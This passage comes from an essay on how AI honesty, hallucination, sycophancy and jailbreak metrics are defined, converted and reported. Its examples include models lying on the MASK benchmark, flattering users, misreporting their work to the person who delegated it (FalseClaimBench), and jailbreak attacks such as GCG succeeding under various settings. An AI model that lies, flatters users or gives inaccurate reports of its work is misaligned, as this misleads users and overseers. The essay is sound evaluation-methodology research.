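| 1 − P(lie), MASK's main score | 1 − 30/100 | 70% |
| 1 − P(lie), leaving out scenarios with no belief | 1 − 30/90 | 67% |
| Honest share of committed answers | 40 / (40 + 30) | 57% |
| Honest share of all scenarios | 40 / 100 | 40% |

All four could reasonably be called an "honesty score". The first suits a reader who wants to know how often the model lies and does not mind refusals. The last suits a reader who needs a direct answer and has no use for an evasion.

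The choice strongly affects the published results. Ren and colleagues write that no model shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although their full results give 47.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude lied in 26.6% of scenarios, so its honesty score is 73.4%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Honest | Lies | 1 − P(lie) | Honest share of committed answers |
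|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 51% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have nearly the same main honesty score, but Claude gave an honest answer more than twice as often. Llama's score was close to Claude's because it evaded or showed no consistent belief in half of the scenarios.

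The smallest Llama model is a more extreme case, with the best main score in the full results but the lowest share of honest answers. It gave a definite answer so rarely that few of its responses could count as lies. When it did give one, it contradicted its belief about half the time. Random answers to yes-or-no propositions would do the same, so even its "lies" may be mostly confusion.

An intervention can also raise the main score in two ways, by replacing lies with honest statements or by replacing them with evasions. When Ren and colleagues instructed Llama 2 7B to be honest and truthful, its score improved by 12.2 points, but the score alone does not show which of these happened.

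They also report a stricter version, in which they run each scenario ten times and count it as a lie if the model lies in any run. This is a best-of-k rate applied to lying. Under this rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate rises from 26.6% to 42.1%, and the smallest Llama's from 13.1% to 35.8%. If a paper reported "P(lie)" without the number of runs, the smallest Llama could appear to lie half as often as Claude or considerably more often than Claude, depending on which rule produced each figure.

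### Accuracy mistaken for honesty

MASK contributes to the study of drift mainly by separating honesty from accuracy, two quantities that developers had reported under one name. Ren and colleagues argue that many benchmarks claiming to measure honesty actually measure accuracy. They give the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provide "accurate and factual information". More capable models know more facts, so they do better on such a test even if they are no less willing to lie.

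TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew, because larger models had picked up more popular misconceptions, and then rose as models grew larger still. Anyone who took TruthfulQA as a measure of honesty would have concluded that scaling up eventually makes models more honest. Papers that reported such gains appeared to agree about honesty, but this was a false consensus because they had all measured knowledge.

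Ren and colleagues tested how accuracy and honesty scores related to training compute across 27 models from five families. Accuracy rose with compute (rank correlation 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60).

The first correlation is convincing, but the second, between scale and honesty, depends on how honesty is defined. Small models often have no consistent belief in a scenario, and the main score counts those scenarios in their favour. When Ren and colleagues left those scenarios out, the negative correlation became weaker. When they also required honesty across ten runs, it disappeared. In a footnote to a post introducing *The MASK Benchmark*, they wrote that they were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it declines.

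Their own table shows how a further definition could complicate even that conclusion.

| Model | Honest | Lies | 1 − P(lie) | Honest share of committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 84.6% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.7% | 33.8% | 66.2% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.2% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 32% |

From 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, the honest share of all scenarios almost doubles while the main score drops by 18 points. Both changes occur because the larger model takes a position more often, sometimes honestly and sometimes not. A paper that used the honest share would report that honesty improves with size over this range, while one that used the main score would report that it declines. From 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, all three scores fall, so the conclusion that honesty does not improve with size is better supported for larger models, at least in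 this model family.

### One developer's series: xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, used MASK to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, so a change in the metric could affect release decisions as well as comparisons between papers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK for deployment. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept the same limit in December.

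The table shows the rates reported for successive models.

| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | MASK | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | MASK | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | "Modified version" of MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
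| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, was well over the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) appeared six days after the framework. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, xAI explained in the card that it did not consider the MASK result a serious concern because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The post objects that the limit made no exception for a model's capabilities or intended use.

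A limit on the dishonesty rate also doesn't specify which model configuration it applies to. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives rates for Grok 4 Fast that were under the limit with reasoning switched on and over it with reasoning switched off.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses the original definition of P(lie) and a set of 1,000 questions. With that many questions, a 95% confidence interval around 49% runs from about 46% to 52%, so the result does not establish which side of the limit the model was on. xAI writes in the card that honesty training lowered the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, although both versions of it lied more often than Grok 4. The two statements are compatible if the comparison is with Grok 4.1 before that training, but the card gives no figure for that.

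The limit was more lenient than it sounds because the denominator included scenarios where the model took no clear position. In the results of Ren and colleagues, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all scenarios, which would have met the limit, but in 67% of the scenarios where it took a clear position.

### What changed in the 2026 cards

The test used in the series first changed in April 2026, when xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27% on a "modified version of the MASK dataset" without describing the modification. The card concludes that the model is significantly more honest than Grok 4, which it lists at 43%, the same as in November. It does not state whether xAI retested Grok 4 on the modified version. If xAI did not, some of the 16-point improvement may come from the change in the test.

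The name changed to MASK-Rectified in July, in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). According to a footnote, a response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. The card describes the data only as "derived from MASK". Single answers to the 1,000-question test could produce a rate of 0.6% or 0.7% but not 0.67%, so the number of questions counted, the number of runs or the way of averaging them must be different.

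One argument for the correction is that a model writing a villain's dialogue is not lying, any more than an actor speaking a false line is. But Ren and colleagues had already tried to exclude obviously fictional scenarios and had kept ones in which the output could mislead a real audience, such as press statements. The original grading counts a false press statement as a lie when the model writes it in the role of a company spokesperson. Under the new grading, the result depends on how the judge interprets "role-playing", and the cards do not include the judge's instructions.

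The effect of the new role-play rule on the score is unknown, because neither the Grok 4.5 card nor xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a score under the original grading, which a bridge run would have supplied. The published figures are consistent with both a large effect and a small one. If Grok 4.5 would have scored 40% under the original grading, the rule removed 98% of the lies from the count, and the model is about as dishonest as Grok 4 by the old measure. If it would have scored 1%, the rule removed a third of them, and nearly all of the improvement since Grok 4 is real.

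Comparing Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.6 is safer, because xAI reports both under the new name in one card. The rate rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. The 1.90% comes from the card's 17 August revision, which lists corrected MASK results among its changes. Readers may also see 3.80% for Grok 4.6, which does not match the revised card.

xAI also dropped the limit during the same period. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, does not mention MASK or give a numerical limit for dishonesty. In the Grok 4.5 card two weeks later, xAI describes the MASK result as a release indicator rather than a pass-or-fail test. Even if xAI had kept the limit of "less than 1 out of 2", the new grading would have changed what it required.

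xAI has disclosed a break of this kind more fully elsewhere. In the Grok 4.1 card, it reports that earlier refusal tests had mistakenly used only the English prompts, and warns that the new multilingual results are not directly comparable with the old ones.

### Hallucination rates

"Hallucination rate" also refers to several different calculations, and readers often take it as a sign of a model's honesty. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, defines it as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. This version measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined.

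Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its hallucination rate by this definition is 60%, but it gets only 24% of the questions wrong. The table applies the other formulas in this section to the same 100 responses.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error rate | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Error rate among attempted questions | 24 / (60 + 24) | 29% |
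| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | 24 / (24 + 16) | 60% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA's formula) | (60 + 16) / 100 | 76% |
| Prudence (Yang and colleagues, model compared with itself) | 16 / (24 + 16) | 40% |
| Honesty (Yang and colleagues, model compared with itself) | (40% + 100%) / 2 | 70% |

Prudence here is 100% minus the hallucination rate, so the two scores measure the same thing, although one appears in work on honesty and the other in work on factual errors. MASK's score is missing because the responses alone don't show what the model believed.

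A model can have a high hallucination rate of this kind without often being wrong. If the model learned more facts and answered 80 questions correctly, got 16 wrong and declined 4, its error rate would fall from 24% to 16% while its hallucination rate rose from 60% to 80%. A user who asks typical questions would be better off with the updated model. The hallucination rate matters more to a user who relies on the model to decline questions it can't answer correctly.

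Developers use the term "hallucination rate" differently. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI defines it as how often the model makes unsupported or fabricated claims in a single response to a request for information. A separate grader checks the statements against known or retrieved facts. By this measure, Grok 4.5 scored 0.98%, GPT-5.5 scored 1.14% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3.35%. Grok 4.6 later scored 1.7%.

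These figures cannot be compared with a rate of 60% from Artificial Analysis, which leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Judging by its description, xAI includes them. xAI also counts a correct answer with an invented supporting detail as a hallucination, while Artificial Analysis counts it as a success. In addition, xAI's wording does not make clear whether its rate is a share of responses or of claims. If one of 20 claims in a response is invented, the rate for that response is 100% under the first reading and 5% under the second.

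The Grok 4.5 card also includes an honesty-related test, FalseClaimBench, which compares an AI agent's report of its work with the state of the files. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, where 100% would mean that everything it reported was fully true. Like TruthfulQA, the test measures whether statements are true, so it cannot separate lies from mistakes. But someone who delegates work to the model would learn more from the roughly 16% of reports that were not fully true than from a dishonesty rate of 0.67%.

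## How to combine results that were measured differently

A reader can sometimes put two scores on one scale even if they are based on different definitions. The options depend mostly on what the papers released, and the table lists them in order of preference.

| Option | What it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from released outputs | Every response, including the failures, with its prompt | Cannot supply attempts that nobody made |
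| Convert by formula | Success counts for each goal, or the raw losses | Cannot change the judge or the test items |
| Correct for judge error | The judge's error rates on the same model and attack | Adds uncertainty |
| Rerun the experiment | The model, the prompts and the code | Takes the most work, and the model may no longer exist |
| Keep the results apart | A record of each definition | Gives no combined figure |

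Rerunning comes fourth because of the work involved, but it is better than a correction when nobody has measured the judge's error rates.

### Recomputing and converting

If two papers both released their model responses, a reader can rescore all of them with the same judge and aggregation rule. This removes every difference in scoring, but differences in prompts and sampling settings remain.

Some papers release only the number of successful attempts at each goal, which is enough to change the aggregation rule. If c of n responses to a goal succeeded, the estimated chance that at least one of k responses succeeds is

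1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k responses drawn at random from the n are all failures. Averaging the estimate over all goals gives the best-of-k rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this estimator for programming tests, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applied it to jailbreaks. The faithful@k score for chains of thought uses the same formula.

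Suppose 1 of 20 responses to a goal succeeded and a reader wants the best-of-10 rate, the chance that at least one of 10 responses succeeds. A random 10 of the 20 responses would include the successful one half the time, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 5% into 1 − (1 − p)^k, with k = 10, gives only 40%. This second method is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The first method is more accurate on average, but it works only when k is no larger than the number of responses sampled.

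An average one-shot success rate over all goals gives only a range for the best-of-10 rate. In the earlier comparison, both systems had a one-shot rate of 20%, but their best-of-10 rates were 20% and 89%, and any value in between is possible.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how success rates vary between goals with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For example, a beta distribution with a mean of 20%, where most goals almost always fail and a few almost always succeed, gives a best-of-10 rate of 46%. Fitting the curve also requires counts for each goal, but the fitted curve can be used to estimate rates for more attempts than anyone made, as long as the real success rates vary in roughly the way the curve assumes.

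Loss-recovered scores convert from one ablation baseline to another if the raw losses are available:

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (old damaged loss − original loss) / (new damaged loss − original loss)

In the earlier example, the original loss was 2, zero ablation gave 13 and mean ablation gave 7. A zero-ablation score of 0.91 therefore becomes a mean-ablation score of 1 − 0.09 × 11/5 = 0.80. The original and damaged losses do not depend on the sparse autoencoder, so if a paper leaves them out, anyone with the same model and texts can measure them.

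Rounding makes this conversion imprecise when scores are close to 1. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B raises the loss by about 17, so a published score of 0.98 could correspond to a rise of 0.26 to 0.43. A paper that reports the losses themselves avoids this problem.

### Correcting for judge error

Solving the earlier formula for the expected attack success rate gives the true rate, α, from the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates:

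α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. It removes the false disagreement in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where one judge reported 60% for one system and 46% for another:

- (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50
- (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50

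The correction needs the judge's error rates for each system. If a reader had measured them only on the system with the 46% rate and used them for both, the other system's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 73%. Two equally vulnerable systems would then appear 23 points apart, compared with 14 before the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates like this assumes the judge behaves the same on every model.

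That assumption often fails. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. The paper advises measuring the errors of each combination of model and judge.

Even with the right error rates, the corrected figure is less certain than the reported one. Suppose the 60% comes from 100 responses, and people labelled 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses to measure the judge's errors. The 95% confidence interval around the corrected 50% runs from about 30% to 70%. With a weaker judge (TPR 0.6, FPR 0.4) and the same number of labels, it would run from about 2% to 98%, no matter how many responses the judge scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval that includes this uncertainty and a way to choose what to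 label that narrows it.

The error rates must also use the same unit as the score. A judge's error rates on single responses can't correct a best-of-50 rate, because the judge has 50 chances to raise a false alarm on each goal. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in tests of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the failure patterns, but the reported failure rate counted conversation turns, so the paper treats its correction as a rough illustration. It also warns that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge sets no upper limit on the true rate, since a judge that misses nearly everything may report 0% even when failures are common.

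*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with PPI++, which starts from the rate that people found in a labelled sample. PPI++ adjusts that rate by the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on the sample. If people find 50% of the sample harmful, and the judge flags 58% of the sample and 60% of the full test, adding the full 2-point difference gives 52%. In practice, PPI++ scales the adjustment to reduce noise. It needs a labelled sample from every model.

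Both methods convert the judge's verdicts into those of the people who supplied the labels, so neither can reconcile two definitions of harm. If one paper's labellers counted partial help as harmful and another's did not, the corrected rates will still measure different things.

Safety researchers have used the correction. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) applied it to the rates at which medical chatbots made things up, and ran 10,000 simulations so that the published intervals would include uncertainty about the detector's errors.

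### Rerunning and keeping results apart

A rerun replaces several old measurements with one new set. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used one procedure to test 12 open models for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. It found the effect consistently in only two models. The paper also compared two definitions of the effect, one based on the average alignment score and one on the share of misaligned responses. They agreed in 22 of 23 tests, so a difference in definition does not always change the conclusion.

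Reruns can also reveal causes that no conversion would. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in response length in the training data. Once they evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again.

When none of these options is available, the results should stay in separate tables, each labeled with the definition used. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreaks, groups published success rates by how the original researchers judged success. This separates rates based on human judgment from those based on phrase searches, but a group such as "LLM evaluation" can still contain results from different judge models and different numbers of attempts.

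### How false consensus arises

Several teams' results can agree because the teams share a lenient measure. Nguyen and colleagues repeated harmful requests unchanged and measured a 100% success rate by searching for refusal phrases. A rubric gave 50%, and their informal reading of the responses gave 42%. If ten teams each tested a new jailbreak with repeated attempts and a phrase search, all ten might report nearly 100%, even if the jailbreaks had no effect.

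Some scales push every score towards 1. With zero ablation in the residual stream of Gemma-7B, a sparse autoencoder that raises the loss by 0.02 scores 0.999, and one that raises it ten times as much scores 0.988. Allowing many attempts has the same effect on attack success rates. After 392 attempts, a goal that is met in 1% of attempts is almost as certain to count as met as one that is met in 10%.

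Results can also agree because they measure something other than the intended construct, as when developers treat truthfulness scores as evidence of honesty. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), common tests for emergent misalignment can count a loss of ability as a change in behaviour, and models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A commenter on the LessWrong post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* worries that readers who see a rate of 10% will assume the model is broadly misaligned, when it may misbehave on only one topic, such as gender roles.

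Different aggregation rules can produce equal numbers by coincidence. Suppose one paper reports a 20% one-shot rate and another reports a 20% best-of-10 rate for a second system, using the same goals and judge. If all goals are equally hard, the second system's success rate per attempt is

1 − (1 − 0.20)^(1/10) = 2.2%

If the second system instead always complies with a fifth of the goals and never with the rest, its rate per attempt is 20%. The table shows what a reader can infer about each system without counts for each goal.

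| | One-shot rate | Best-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 20% (reported) | 20% to 89% |
| Second system | 2.2% to 20% | 20% (reported) |

Although the two systems have equal headline figures, the first is at least as vulnerable as the second on either measure, apart from sampling noise, and could be about nine times as vulnerable per attempt.

### How false disagreement arises

Two papers can falsely appear to disagree because they made different measurement choices. One may use a stricter judge, allow fewer attempts, or leave out cases that the other includes.

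Excluded cases are easy to overlook when comparing rates. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) trained a model on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences and sampled 1,200 responses. A judge rated 918 coherent and 54 of those misaligned, a rate of 5.88%. Out of all 1,200 responses, the rate would be 4.5%. The paper calls its results comparable with the 4.01% that another study found after training on deliberately misaligned code. That comparison holds only if both studies excluded incoherent responses and used similar judges and cut-offs.

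Benchmarks that measure a trait differently can also disagree about how models rank. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested in *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues) but the least in *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *SycEval* measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact. *ELEPHANT* measures whether it protects the user's self-image, for instance by endorsing their side of a personal conflict. A model could easily do one without the other. Some of the contrast may also come from the models tested, because *SycEval* used Gemini 1.5 Pro and a later version might behave differently.

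### Why counting papers fails

When results can't be converted to a common metric, counting the papers for and against a claim can mislead, because papers that use the same judge share its errors and so aren't independent evidence. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 30% of harmless responses. If twelve papers used it to test twelve jailbreaks that never work, all twelve would report success rates of about 30%. The count would be twelve to none in favor of the claim that jailbreaks work, entirely because of the judge's error.

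Averaging results from papers that share a judge does not reduce the judge's error. Suppose judges typically misstate a success rate by 10 percentage points in either direction. Averaging ten papers with unrelated judges reduces the typical error to 10/√10, or about 3 points, but it stays at 10 if all ten papers use the same judge. Cochrane, which sets standards for reviews of medical evidence, warns of a similar mistake in clinical research, where counting a shared group of patients twice makes a result look more precise than it is.

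Using different judges helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula for the number of independent judges in a panel of k is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 independent judges. If r stayed the same, no number of extra judges could raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

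*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Papers that use judges from different companies therefore provide more evidence than papers that share a judge, but are still not independent. Shared test prompts create the same problem, since a harmless question mislabeled as harmful affects every paper that uses it.

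### What heterogeneity statistics can show

Meta-analysis combines results from several studies into a weighted average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. It includes statistics for heterogeneity, which is variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, explain the main ones. The chi-squared statistic, Q, tests whether chance alone could explain the differences. I² is the percentage of the variation in results that comes from heterogeneity:

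I² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / Q, or 0 if this is negative

where the degrees of freedom are the number of studies minus one. Tau² is the estimated variance of the true values between studies, and its square root, tau, is their standard deviation.

These statistics can show that something differs, but not what. The three scoring rules in the invented example at the start gave 25%, 29% and 40% for the same model. If three studies each used one of these rules and got these figures, the statistics would depend on the size of the studies.

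| Responses per study | Q | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 108 | 98% |

The definitions differ by the same amount in both rows. With small studies, I² does not reflect the difference at all. With large studies it does, but it would be similar if all three studies had used the same rule on three different models. Tau is more useful in the large studies because it is in the metric's units. It is about 8 points, which a reader can compare with the size of the effect under discussion.

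AI tests often contain thousands of items, so I² is often close to 100% and carries little information. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) pooled 20 studies of software that detects whether a text is positive or negative. Q was 518,042, and the average accuracy was 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 85%. That interval shows the uncertainty about the average, and individual systems may fall far outside it.

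These statistics cannot detect a false consensus. I² would be 0% for the 20% one-shot rate and the 20% best-of-10 rate. It would also be 0% for ten studies that used the same lenient judge and got the same inflated result.

Random-effects meta-analysis allows the true values to vary between studies, but this does not by itself solve the problem of mixed definitions. Deeks and colleagues caution that when differences in method cause the variation, the average is right only if the biases are symmetrical, which they consider unlikely. For example, many early jailbreak studies shared a test that tended to overcount successes. Even an unbiased average of one-shot and best-of-k success rates would not describe any particular attacker.

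Researchers can include the metric's definition in the analysis by recording the judge and the number of attempts for every result, then checking whether these predict differences in the results. This method is called meta-regression. Deeks and colleagues advise planning such checks in advance and warn that they are of little value with very few studies. If the studies with strict judges were also the ones that tested newer models, no analysis could separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the model.

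Another advantage of clinical meta-analyses is that they usually combine differences between two groups in the same trial. A lenient outcome measure inflates the results in both groups, so part of the error cancels out. Jailbreak researchers could pool each attack's gain over plain requests, provided each paper measured both with the same judge and number of attempts. Some error would remain, because a judge's mistakes still shrink the difference and may vary between attacks. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) pools such differences across several models, but within a single study that gave every model the same tests.

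### Evidence syntheses in alignment research

Formal pooling of results across alignment papers appears to be very rare. Twelve searches in December 2026 (six on arXiv, two on PubMed and four on the web) found no meta-analysis of papers on jailbreak robustness, sycophancy, emergent misalignment or chain-of-thought faithfulness. The search for faithfulness covered only arXiv, so it is more likely to have missed a meta-analysis published elsewhere.

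The nearest example is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined 12 results on whether language models persuade people better than humans do. The average difference was close to zero (0.023 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.099), but the results varied more than chance alone would explain (I² = 76%). The average therefore does not show that models and people are equally persuasive in every setting.

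Alignment researchers have published systematic reviews without pooling the results. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) screened 2,207 records and included 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They judged that the studies' benchmarks, threat models and judges differed too much for a pooled estimate to be meaningful. For each attack, they recorded the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts where the paper stated them. If these details were missing, they kept only a narrower claim in words. They did not use vote counting, and they avoided comparing numbers when a difference in procedure changed the estimand.

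This avoided a false consensus but limited what the reviewers could conclude. The review can describe which measurement problems recur and recommend reporting ability, robustness and disclosure separately. It does not estimate how vulnerable models are overall or assess whether they are becoming safer.

*Jailbreaking LLMs*, a survey of work from 2022 to 2025, reports in its abstract that advanced automated attacks succeed 90–99% of the time on models with public weights, and that attacks without access to the model's internals succeed 80–94% of the time on companies' closed models. From this it concludes that there is a persistent gap between attack and defence. That may be true, but these ranges are weak evidence for it unless the underlying papers used similar judges and numbers of attempts. The ranges also can't show that closed models are slightly safer, because changing the judge alone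 can move a success rate by far more than the difference between the two ranges.

Security researchers have preferred to rerun attacks under common conditions. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2025) notes that papers test the same named attack with different query budgets, sampling settings and judges, and offers a unified evaluation. *SoK* (2026) compares 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, finds that 20 of them evaluate attacks by success rate alone, and proposes a wider set of measures. Both approaches produce comparable new results but do not combine the older ones.

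Reviews of sycophancy research have mostly sorted definitions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy. *A Scoping Review of Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Littlejohn and Garrard, 2026) examined 26 papers and proposed a standard classification of test procedures. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. Forty-four of those papers tested whether models openly give in to a user's factual error, and only one covered subtle deference to a user's supposed competence.

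Sorting the papers led Ye and colleagues to conclude that the literature contains much evidence about one behaviour and little about others, rather than to estimate how sycophantic models are. They also found that differences between benchmarks make cumulative claims hard to sustain. A developer that reduces factual capitulation therefore can't cite this literature as evidence that its model flatters people less.

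Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. But the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count as sycophantic, so part of that agreement may be a false consensus.

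## How to report a metric so that later work can use it

The most reliable ways to combine results need details that only the original researchers have, such as the responses themselves or the number of successes for each goal. Saving these during an experiment takes little effort, but nobody can reconstruct them once the model or the judge is no longer available.

Papers should also define the construct that their metric is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the construct, but they considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only about 41% of the papers therefore gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they target concepts such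 as harmlessness. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

### A checklist for any score

A paper should name the exact version of the model tested and give the following details for each score.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Formula | The equation, including any baseline and any cut-off that turns a rating into a success |
| Denominator | What one unit is (a goal, a response, a claim) and how many there were |
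| Exclusions | How many cases dropped out and why, and whether they left the total or counted as failures |
| Judge | The model and version, and its full instructions |
| Aggregation | The number of attempts per item and the rule for combining them |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum length, system prompt, chat template and numerical precision |
| Item set | The name and version, and which items the researchers used if not all of them |

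Shared code can record many of these details automatically. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the sampling settings matter. They ran the GCG attack on one Llama 3.1 model under several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate was 77% with Meta's recommended chat template, the formatting that separates the user's message from the model's reply. It was 85% with the template in a popular software library, and 71% with Meta's template and the model's parameters stored less precisely. Leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%.

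Papers need to report the item set with the same care. Beyer and colleagues found jailbreak papers that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests from larger sets, often with little or no explanation of the selection. To compare fairly with such a paper, later teams have to rerun the older methods on a new selection, which takes more computing time than the first team saved.

Each of the four main metrics also needs one extra item.

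| Metric | Extra item | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The number of successes for each goal | Work out the rate for any smaller number of attempts |
| Loss recovered | The original, reconstructed and damaged losses | Convert the score to another baseline |
| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | The name of the test and the number of cases it could examine | See which reasoning the score describes |
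| Honesty score | Separate counts of honest answers, lies, evasions and missing beliefs | Compute any of the usual honesty scores |

As with loss recovered, a report of circuit faithfulness needs to include the performance of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model.

A complete report of an attack success rate fits in a short paragraph. The model, judge and numbers in this one are invented.

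> The best-of-10 attack success rate was 46% (46 of 100 goals; 95% confidence interval 37% to 56%). The one-shot rate was 20% (200 of 1,000 responses). We used all 100 requests in Set X, version 1.2. The target was the June 2026 version of Model M, run with the default system prompt and chat template at full precision, temperature 1.0 and at most 512 tokens. Model J, version 3, scored the responses using the instructions in Appendix B. We counted scores above 0.5 as successes and the 12 empty replies as failures. On 100 responses labelled by hand, the judge flagged 45 of 50 harmful ones and 1 of 50 harmless ones. The results file lists the successes for each goal.

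A reader who needs a best-of-5 rate can compute it from the results file, and can also see that the judge wrongly flags about 2% of harmless responses. If those errors were random, a model that never complied would still have a best-of-10 rate of 18%, so the 46% probably includes some false alarms.

### Outputs and components

Releasing the output for every item lets other researchers find errors that an average hides. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on fourteen public benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the Pythia model's official responses were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another test, the two runs used different questions, although both followed the same recipe. The averages would have shown only that the scores differed. *AI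 Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for routine releases in a common format, so that researchers can audit findings and compare them across studies.

Safety researchers have good reasons to withhold some outputs. Successful jailbreaks can contain dangerous instructions, and developers may train on published test items, by accident or on purpose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that party's statement. A jailbreak team could also publish the judge's verdict on each response without the text. Readers could then recompute the results under a different aggregation rule, though not with a different judge.

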